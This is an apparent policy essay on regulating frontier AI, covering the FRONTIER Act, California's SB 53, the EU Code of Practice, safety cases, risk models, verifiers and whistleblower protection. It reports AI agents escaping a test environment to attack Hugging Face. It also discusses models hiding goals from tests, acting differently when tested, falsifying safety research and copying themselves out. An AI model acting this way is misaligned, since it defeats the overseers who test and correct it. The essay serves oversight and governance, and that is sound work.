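The FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives does set a standard, defining "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This standard sets no upper limit on risk if the benefits are large enough. Suppose a model is expected to bring $500 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of killing four million people. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, the expected loss is $400 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even without a $1 million safeguard that could halve the risk, whereas the "reasonably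 practicable" rule would require that safeguard.

The bill uses all three burdens of proof. A large developer must follow a framework that it writes itself. A licensed outside verifier judges whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards reach the acceptable level. If the Secretary of Commerce suspends a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk and the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the suspension.

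Very large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per day for refusing the verifier access or failing to respond to its report, but the list of punishable violations does not include falling short of the acceptable level. Unless the danger is imminent, a developer could therefore answer a bad report with a plan that the verifier considers inadequate, and carry on. The bill also requires the regulator to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might close this gap.

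### How a safety case works and where it breaks

A developer that has to prove safety can present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose the developer's main claim is that it can test hacking agents without endangering anyone outside the company. It would divide this into smaller claims: the test environment has no route to the internet, the agents cannot cooperate, and staff would notice an escape within an hour. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as a report from hired hackers who tried to break out of the test environment. An examiner can challenge any step and easily spot missing evidence.

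All three of those smaller claims would have been false for the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. A safety case written in June might well have included them anyway, but an examiner who demanded evidence of isolation would at least have had a chance of finding the hole before the agents did.

A safety case fails if its author overlooks a danger, and the author usually wants the case to succeed. A model that recognises a test can also behave differently during it, so that good results support a false claim. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that safety cases are not designed to cover every danger or to estimate how likely each one is. A safety case alone therefore cannot show that a model's risk is below a numerical limit. The paper suggests using quantitative risk models to estimate the likelihoods.

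### How well can anyone estimate the risk?

Those risk models are still immature. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and focus on cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control. They want regulators to use quantitative models, so their account of the models' weaknesses is more convincing.

One leading method for estimating risk divides an attack into steps. Analysts estimate how often attackers try, how likely they are to complete each step and how much damage would follow. Experts then judge how far an AI model with given test scores would change each estimate. A computer simulates the whole attack many times, drawing values from the experts' ranges, and produces a range for the expected annual damage. Nuclear engineers have analyzed accidents in a similar way since the 1970s, but they can list most of the ways a reactor fails, which nobody can do for a general-purpose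 AI system.

Most current risk models also treat the steps of an attack as independent. If an attack has five steps and a novice has a 10% chance at each, the chance of completing all five is then 1 in 100,000. But an AI model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. In the extreme case where a single ability decides all five, the chance is 10%, which is 10,000 times higher.

Analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios, so many methods in effect produce a lower bound on the total risk, but a regulator enforcing a limit needs an upper bound. The estimates also can't be checked against past events, as flood models can, because catastrophes of this kind have never happened. Some researchers use language models in place of scarce human experts, so their estimates of AI risk depend on the judgment of AI systems.

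The EU's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what that is. Risk models are more useful for comparing precautions than for estimating damage, because two models can give widely different damage estimates and still show that the same safeguard would reduce the damage most.

### The case against using probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject using such estimates to weigh costs against benefits. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

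They also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own, a "speculative" risk, because the true risk may be zero and further research could show this. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. They object to restrictions such as licensing on moral grounds, arguing that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

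Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from unpredictable shocks. They recommend "no regret" policies that would help whether or not AI becomes extremely dangerous, including transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and stronger technical defences. They also favour open models and competition, though more cautiously, conceding that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because these are hard to enforce and create single points of failure.

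The 2026 Hugging Face attack weakens one part of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expected a badly behaved system to fail in minor roles long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them. However, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that many defences lie outside the AI developer.

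### Deciding without a reliable number

If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show that it is small. The claim that restrictions would make a catastrophe more likely is also an uncertain estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late.

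One response is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of proof is no reason to postpone protection when harm could be severe and irreversible. Taken strictly, the principle would forbid every option, because delaying AI could also lead to deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reject precaution because they think people can learn little about AI's risks before deploying it.

A narrower argument is that delaying a release can be worth more than releasing immediately. Suppose releasing a model would bring $100 billion in benefits, with a 5% chance of also causing an irreversible loss of $1.5 trillion. The expected loss is $75 billion, so immediate release has an expected value of $25 billion and passes a simple cost-benefit test. Now suppose six more months of testing would reduce the benefits by $10 billion but reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer could then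 release it only if it is safe, with a 95% chance of gaining $90 billion and a 5% chance of gaining nothing, for an expected value of $85.5 billion.

With these figures and no false alarms, waiting is better if the tests would catch more than about one in seven dangerous models. If they would catch none, waiting wastes $10 billion. A delay is therefore much easier to defend when the developer will use it to learn something, though less so if a careless rival would gain a permanent lead in the meantime.

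Some measures are worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates. Suppose testing and incident reporting cost $1 billion per year and reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people by a tenth. At $10 million per life, that catastrophe would be a loss of $10 trillion, so the benefit of the measures exceeds their cost if its annual probability is above 0.1%. Someone who puts the probability at 0.2% and someone who puts it at 20% can both support them. If the same reduction cost $100 billion per year, the threshold would be 10%, and only the second person would have reason to support it.

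Inexpensive measures like these overlap with Narayanan and Kapoor's "no regret" list, so the main dispute is about costly restrictions. A capability threshold could narrow it. The state would have the burden of proof for most models, but the burden would shift to the developer once tests showed that its model could, for example, guide a novice through making a pathogen or break out of a secure test environment. The restriction would then be based on what a particular model had done in a test, which is harder for a reasonable person to reject than a forecast.

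## What should developers have to do during training, internal use and release?

A test for dangerous capabilities protects people only if someone runs it before the model can do harm, which may be long before release. Duties that begin at release can therefore come too late. OpenAI never meant to release the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, for example. A thief can also copy a model as soon as its weights exist, and a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

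The most detailed requirements come from California and the European Union. California's SB 53 has applied to developers since January 2026. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for models with systemic risk, and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into ten commitments on safety and security. CSET describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A developer that does not sign it must still meet the Act's duties in some other way.

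Suppose a developer with several billion dollars in annual revenue plans to train a model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sell it in both places.

### Before and during training

Under the Code, the developer writes a safety framework that sets out tiers of risk, the safeguards for each tier and an estimate of when the developer's models will reach the next tier. The estimate matters because some safeguards take months to build. But the developer can finalise the framework up to four weeks after it notifies the Commission about the model, so training may already have begun.

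During training, the developer runs fairly light tests at "trigger points" it chooses, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute or the model gets access to new tools. If it tested only each time total compute doubled, a training run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have a test at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and no other until the end. Extra tests at fixed dates would close that gap. If the results are worrying, the developer has to assess the model more thoroughly, and it may continue development only if it judges the risk acceptable.

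SB 53 does not separately require developers to test models during training. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how the developer sets capability thresholds, checks whether a model has reached them, and reviews these assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". A framework that scheduled the first test after training ended could comply.

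### Protecting the weights

Even good safeguards on the official version of a model don't restrict someone who steals its weights, because the thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders, but sets no minimum level of protection. The Code sets a minimum by requiring the developer to plan for an outside attacker equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The developer must also plan for insiders and any other attackers it expects. For a leading model, those other attackers would presumably include foreign intelligence services, which can spend far more than €1 million.

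To meet this goal, the developer keeps a register of every copy of the weights, encrypts them, runs background checks on staff who could access them, and reviews access at least every six months. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

The Code counts AI models as insiders. The developer therefore has to isolate its models so that they cannot copy themselves out, and check training data for signs of tampering, which could expose an attempt to plant a secret loyalty. These security duties end if the developer publishes the weights. They also don't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download, since a thief could download the more capable model instead.

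### When the model works for its maker

Suppose the developer finishes training in March and plans to start selling the model in September. In the meantime, thousands of copies write code for its successor, design experiments and grade the successor's safety tests. If the model has learned to hide its mistakes, it could train its successor to do the same and then approve it. The research might also move too fast for the staff to check. By September, people and systems that no customer or regulator had seen could already have made the most dangerous decisions.

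The Code covers part of this danger. It lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk, and lets a developer use a model only if the developer judges the risk acceptable. But the Code generally requires the full assessment only before a model goes on sale, so from March to September the developer might run only the lighter tests. The developer must report to the European AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) on how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, but it would normally do so only at release.

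SB 53 addresses internal use more directly. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, but the state can learn from them about a dangerous model months before its release.

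The weakness is that developers largely decide, through their own frameworks, when to make an assessment. The law also does not define "extensively", so a company could argue that a few hundred agents in one research team do not count.

A stronger rule would require developers to complete the full assessment before a model could change training code, training data or monitoring systems. A person would have to approve important changes, and developers could not rely solely on a model to evaluate its own safety tests or its successor's. These limits would slow research, so they need to apply to competitors as well.

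### Release and afterwards

The Code requires the developer to complete a full risk assessment before the September launch. The developer identifies the risks, estimates their likelihood and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable with a margin for error. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

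Testers have to try at least as hard as the people who might misuse the model. They get the version with the fewest safeguards and enough computing power to find its full capabilities. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must usually take part.

The developer then gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's behaviour in each relevant evaluation. If a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, there is a 95% chance that none of five samples will show it. The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. It can ask for more samples, but it would first have to suspect that five were too few.

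SB 53 requires a public transparency report for each new frontier model. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may remove details to protect trade secrets or security, but has to keep the full version for five years.

Neither California nor the Code makes developers wait for approval before releasing a model. A company can publish its SB 53 report at the same time as it releases the model. The Code allows the full Model Report to arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and the developer sends its main justification without delay.

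The Code requires developers to look for new abilities and misuse after release, for example by collecting reports from users, paying people who find faults and watching for malware. They must update the Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, and complete a new assessment before releasing a change that would seriously undermine the original safety argument. For example, a model that was safe as a chatbot may be dangerous once it can control a computer. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified model but leaves most monitoring to the developer's framework.

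Developers have longer to bring older models into compliance with the Act. The deadline for models released before August 2025 is 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Publishing a plan or reaching a result

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. This is more than a duty to publish, because the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the company's own rules. But the company chooses what those rules require. Suppose its framework promises that managers will "consider additional safeguards as appropriate" if a model can help make a pathogen. Managers who meet, decide against more safeguards and release the model have kept that promise. If the law required a result instead, they would have to answer for whether the release was safe enough.

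The closest thing to such a duty was the RAISE Act's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which New York dropped, but the act does add some enforcement. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

California had also retreated from a stricter approach in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53 "much narrower" than that bill and "very light-touch". Industry lobbying then weakened SB 53 further, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

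The Code falls between the two approaches. A developer that judges a model's risks unacceptable may not proceed, but the developer chooses the criteria for that judgment. The Code's security provisions come closest to requiring a particular result, because they describe the attacker that the defences must withstand.

Legislators could demand more results of this kind, because outsiders can check some of them. Hired hackers can try to steal the weights. An examiner can put an agent in a test environment and see whether it reaches the internet, or time how long staff take to shut down every copy. Nobody can run a similar test to show that a model has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing an epidemic, so the law still has to regulate how the developer investigates and makes decisions about that danger.

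### OpenAI's call for a stronger SB 53

On 22 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the proposal, which would require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Developers would also have to strengthen protection throughout development against models that circumvent their own security.

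Engadget calls this a "surprising 180". Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* considers the proposal a change of emphasis, noting that an OpenAI letter of August 2025 had warned about fragmented regulation without naming SB 53.

The proposal implies that the law does not clearly require anyone to watch a model while it is being trained or tested. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address models that evade oversight during internal use, but it does not specify live monitoring. The Hugging Face attack also caused far less harm than the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore treat similar break-ins as an ordinary security problem and still have a compliant framework.

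OpenAI's amendment would help, but its monitoring duty is designed to catch a repeat of the last accident. It covers attacks on other organisations' systems and might miss an agent that quietly falsified its developer's safety research. Monitoring also has to be quick. The monitoring OpenAI already had in July took eight days to raise the alarm.

OpenAI made its request nine days before California's legislative session ended on 31 August. Legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on the final day, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, but no amendment to SB 53 of the kind OpenAI requested is known to have become law. On 18 November, California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that they include security standards and continuing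 oversight of developers.

### What the companies promise

SB 53 enforces each large developer's own framework, so the protection it gives depends on what those frameworks contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

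Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if, on every criterion, it matched whichever company did best:

| Area | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance within the company | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

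Companies could triple the median score by copying commitments that at least one competitor has already made. The largest gap is in governance, and closing it needs no scientific breakthrough. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. For loss of control, they typically described research directions instead of the safeguards the assessors were looking for. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

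These scores are based on what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that. The assessors checked whether a commitment exists but did not measure its quality, and the scoring involved judgement. The criteria follow earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who is also one of the assessors. Other experts might choose different weights and get different percentages, but the limits on risk would still be missing.

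In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (September 2025), Coggins, Saeri and colleagues sorted the provisions of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by strength, from actions it allows to actions it requires. They found that it requests evaluations for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement but does not require them. The chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject the advice of OpenAI's internal safety group or decide without it. A board committee oversees these decisions.

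Coggins and colleagues' claim that OpenAI's framework requires nothing depends partly on their method. They reason that the framework is only a PDF, which the company can ignore, but almost any voluntary policy would fail that test. They also measure its priorities against a list of 24 risk categories that includes discrimination and misinformation, which a company can handle in other policies. Their point about the chief executive is stronger because it rests on the framework's own words. It also matters more now that SB 53 is in force, because a chief executive whose framework lets him overrule safety advice can do so without violating the framework.

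Both studies assessed texts from 2025, and companies have changed their frameworks since. Anthropic, the top scorer, dropped its pledge to pause when SB 53 was already in force. The law allows such a change if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Legislators could require, say, 90 days' public notice before a weaker framework takes effect, so that a company could not abandon a promise just as it became expensive to keep.

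### Paperwork, cost and large firms

The low scores support critics who call these duties paperwork. A company can produce hundreds of pages without changing any decisions. But some of the documents have a legal use. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so prosecutors can compare a company's published claims with what it did. Duties to test models, secure their weights and withhold an unacceptable model also require much more than writing documents.

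There appears to be no public estimate of what it costs to comply with SB 53 or the Code's safety chapter. Companies were already doing some of the work before either existed, so part of the cost is not new. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most risk management was still voluntary. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a draft of the Code with what leading companies had already adopted. However, a company that has a practice on paper may still have to spend a lot to meet a legal standard.

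Fixed compliance costs do favour large firms. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million but 0.1% for one that takes in $20 billion. SB 53 spares smaller companies its heavier duties, and the Code lets small and medium-sized firms submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help. Firms just above the thresholds would bear the greatest burden relative to their size.

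Delaying a launch may cost the developer more than the paperwork. If a model would earn $100 million a month, 20 business days of testing before launch would delay almost $100 million in revenue, and the developer might lose some of it to a competitor. Testing during training would shorten the delay because the developer would find some problems earlier.

OpenAI's support for tighter rules does not resolve the concern that such rules favor large firms, since an established company may welcome duties that smaller rivals can barely afford. But the cost of monitoring agents depends partly on how many a company runs, so a developer that cannot afford to monitor 1,200 agents can test fewer at a time.

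## Who should check what developers say?

A developer normally chooses the tests for its own model, runs them and writes up the results. SB 53 penalises false statements about catastrophic risk, but a prosecutor has to show that a statement is false, and the company holds most of the evidence. A useful outside checker needs access to that evidence, the skill to understand it and the freedom to report bad news to someone who can act on it.

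### Who can see what

Government institutes, such as CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, are well placed to test models for weapons risks. Their staff can use classified knowledge that private testers lack, and they don't depend on developers for business. But they mostly examine models, so they learn more about what a model can do than about how its developer behaves. They also need developers' cooperation, and a government that wants its AI industry to grow may not welcome a damaging result from its own institute.

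A private verifier can examine a company's records, security and management as well as its models, if the law gives it access. It can also pay salaries closer to those at AI companies. But it depends on fees, often from the companies it checks.

An evaluator placed inside a company can follow training daily and read monitoring alerts as they arrive. At OpenAI in May 2026, such a person might have heard about the agents' odd behaviour as soon as the first team noticed it. In September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The pledges are voluntary, and the evaluators' usefulness depends heavily on whether they may talk to a regulator or keep their posts after a dispute with management. US bank supervisors also keep examiners inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for the government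 and a bank cannot remove them.

Employees may know things that no outsider would think to ask about. But they usually see only part of what their company does, and speaking up can end their careers.

### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has the most detailed American plan for outside checking. Three Republicans and three Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced it on 23 July 2026. One sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

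The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. Any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 must start again.

The Act requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year to determine whether it has followed its own safety framework. A very large developer must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization", which judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. If a framework calls for a yearly test of whether agents can escape, the auditor would confirm that the test took place, while the verifier could conclude that once a year is far too seldom.

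The text in the U.S. House of Representatives gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the power to license verifiers. An applicant must submit a plan of its tests and methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the methods become obsolete, or if a model the verifier approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards. The second ground does not apply if the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out, so verifiers have a good reason to report problems in writing.

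A verifier may demand unredacted records, access to computer systems and interviews with staff. Its work also covers models that the developer uses only internally. The developer can impose narrow security rules, but the verifier must describe in its report any limits, including these rules, that seriously restrict what it can see.

The assessment is continuous, with a formal cycle at least every six months:

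1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot have it softened first.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion of the plan.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

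If new information invalidates an earlier finding, the verifier must submit another report within seven days. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an accident. If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who may issue an emergency order.

The 72 hours begin when the verifier reaches its conclusion, which could be long after the first suspicious sign. A verifier watching the Hugging Face attack might reasonably have decided that the attack fell below the bill's threshold for a catastrophe. The seven-day report would probably still have been due, because agents escaping unnoticed would contradict any earlier finding that the safeguards were adequate.

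Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Trahan's proposed revisions of 19 November would expand verification and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. That power would prevent developers from keeping inadequate plans in place.

### Illinois, California and the companies' own proposals

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of compliance with its frontier AI safeguards from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. The FRONTIER Act could block those audits, because its preemption clause stops states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in matters that include outside auditing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 315, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the clause's targets, even though one could argue that an existing law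 imposes no new obligations.

Federal verifiers would check more than the Illinois auditors do, so replacing the state audits with federal verification could be worthwhile once the verifiers were at work. But the July text doesn't delay preemption, so the clause would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. If that happened on 1 March 2027, existing large developers would have until March 2028 to publish a federal safety framework and hire an auditor. If the first verifier got its licence in December 2027, very large developers would have until December 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. Trahan's "floor preemption" would avoid most of this gap by leaving stronger state laws in force.

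California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers. An early version gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. This defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. A register makes a bad auditor easier to identify, though it does not show that the others are competent.

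Anthropic's private draft bill would require evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to review each covered developer and its models regularly. Baker Botts reports that the evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft. This resembles the FRONTIER Act, but registration could be much weaker than licensing if the department has to accept anyone who applies.

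### Who pays the auditor, and who can dismiss it

Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator who sponsored the state's frontier AI bill, said colleagues were considering how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also quotes Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, who wants lawmakers to first define what an AI audit would measure.

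Financial auditors have far better answers to Schruers's question, because they have detailed accounting standards and can check a company's books against bank statements, but conflicts of interest have still damaged their work. Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed the next year after years of false accounts. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. The act also gave independent directors the power to hire and dismiss auditors, and created a board to inspect audit firms.

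The record since then is mixed. The board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% of those inspected in 2024. The inspectors choose many audits because they are risky, and a poor audit doesn't prove that the accounts are wrong. Still, these rates are high for a profession with settled standards and two decades of supervision.

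An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence on what to change. Factories there chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports. They became about 80% less likely to report a factory as meeting a pollution limit when it did not, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each change contributed. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the risk of an AI catastrophe.

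Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose and pay their auditors and verifiers. For the annual audit, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. For licensed verifiers, the bill leaves the details on conflicts of interest to future rules and does not specify when a developer may dismiss its verifier. Only a handful of companies would count as very large, so a verifier with two clients might lose half its income by offending one of them.

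The Under Secretary could instead assign verifiers for fixed terms and pay them from a levy on developers. The bill already charges large developers a registration fee, so a levy would not be a big change. Developers could fairly object to a verifier that did not understand their systems, so they could be allowed to reject one candidate, but not to keep rejecting candidates until they got a lenient one.

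Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a law. It relies on the government to revoke the licences of verifiers whose work fails. Revoking licences works well when failures are frequent, but catastrophes are rare. If a careless verifier raises the annual chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, it will probably operate for decades without one and may win clients by charging less. To catch it, the regulator would have to repeat some of the verifier's assessments, which the bill allows.

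Licensed verifiers would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few small organisations would accept work where one mistake could bankrupt them. But near-total immunity removes most of the threat of lawsuits that financial auditors face, which makes the regulator's supervision more important.

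The limits on publication are more reasonable. A developer may redact the public report to protect things like trade secrets and security, but must explain why. The Under Secretary can read the full version and review a disputed redaction. This oversight is stronger than the White House Accord's, under which the auditor reports to the company's own board.

There may not be enough qualified verifiers. Many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and the bill requires verifiers to be independent of the industry. The bill implicitly allows for a shortage, because the duty to hire a verifier would apply only if a licensed one had spare capacity. The Government Accountability Office would have to report every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence.

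### What tests of behaviour can't show

Even an honest, well-paid verifier needs methods that work. Most evaluations give a model tasks and record what it does. The results are good evidence that a model has an ability if it succeeds, for example by breaking into a test network. They are weaker evidence that a model has no hidden goal, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

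Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests, however well run, cannot show that a model has no hidden goal. A model that conceals such a goal during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If a model with such a goal would conceal it in every test, a thousand clean results leave the chance at 5%. If it would reveal the goal in 1% of tests, independently each time, 300 clean results reduce the chance to about 0.3%. Clean results can therefore be evidence against a hidden goal if the model would conceal it imperfectly. But the examiner doesn't know how often the model would reveal it, and so can't infer much about the remaining risk from the number of clean tests alone.

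Seth and Sankarapu compare 21 laws, guidelines and other policies with the access that outside evaluators normally get, and find a mismatch in all seven of their main cases. They checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. They also overstate the demands of SB 53, which requires developers to explain how they manage risk but not to prove that a model has no hidden goals. Their argument fits the FRONTIER Act better, since its verifiers would have to judge whether a developer has done enough about models that could evade control.

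They want developers to supply evidence from inside the model as well. If a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, it would provide three things:

- *A linear probe.* A simple statistical tool reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a prompt will trigger the refusal.
- *Activation patching.* Researchers alter parts of that activity to see which ones the refusal depends on.
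- *A comparison before and after safety training.* This shows whether the training produced the mechanism.

An outside verifier would repeat the work in a secure computing environment, without taking away the model's weights, and publish the result even if the evidence did not hold up.

In one early study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Most alarms could still be false if deception were rare. If 100 out of 100,000 answers were deceptive, the probes would catch at least 95 of them but also flag 999 honest ones, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real.

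These methods are not ready to be a legal requirement. The full set of tests cannot yet be run on the largest models in secure environments, and a probe can give repeatable results while measuring the wrong thing. The paper proposes a voluntary trial and concludes that governments should ask developers for narrower claims if the trial fails. Another approach is to build safeguards, such as strict limits on what a model can access, that would hold even if the model had a hidden goal. Verifiers can test those safeguards directly by attacking them, so for now the safeguards offer firmer evidence than a model's good behaviour.

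### Protecting the people who speak up

SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or punish them for doing so. Employees who have reasonable cause to believe what they report are protected even if they turn out to be wrong.

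The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem, but not to a journalist. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who used it monthly updates, and inform the company's directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

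The main gap in SB 53's special whistleblower protection is that it covers too few people. It excludes an engineer outside the safety teams who discovers that a model is falsifying research, and a contractor who grades the tests that reveal it. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected illegality, but much dangerous AI work is legal. The simplest improvement would be to extend SB 53's protection to everyone who works for a frontier developer, including contractors.

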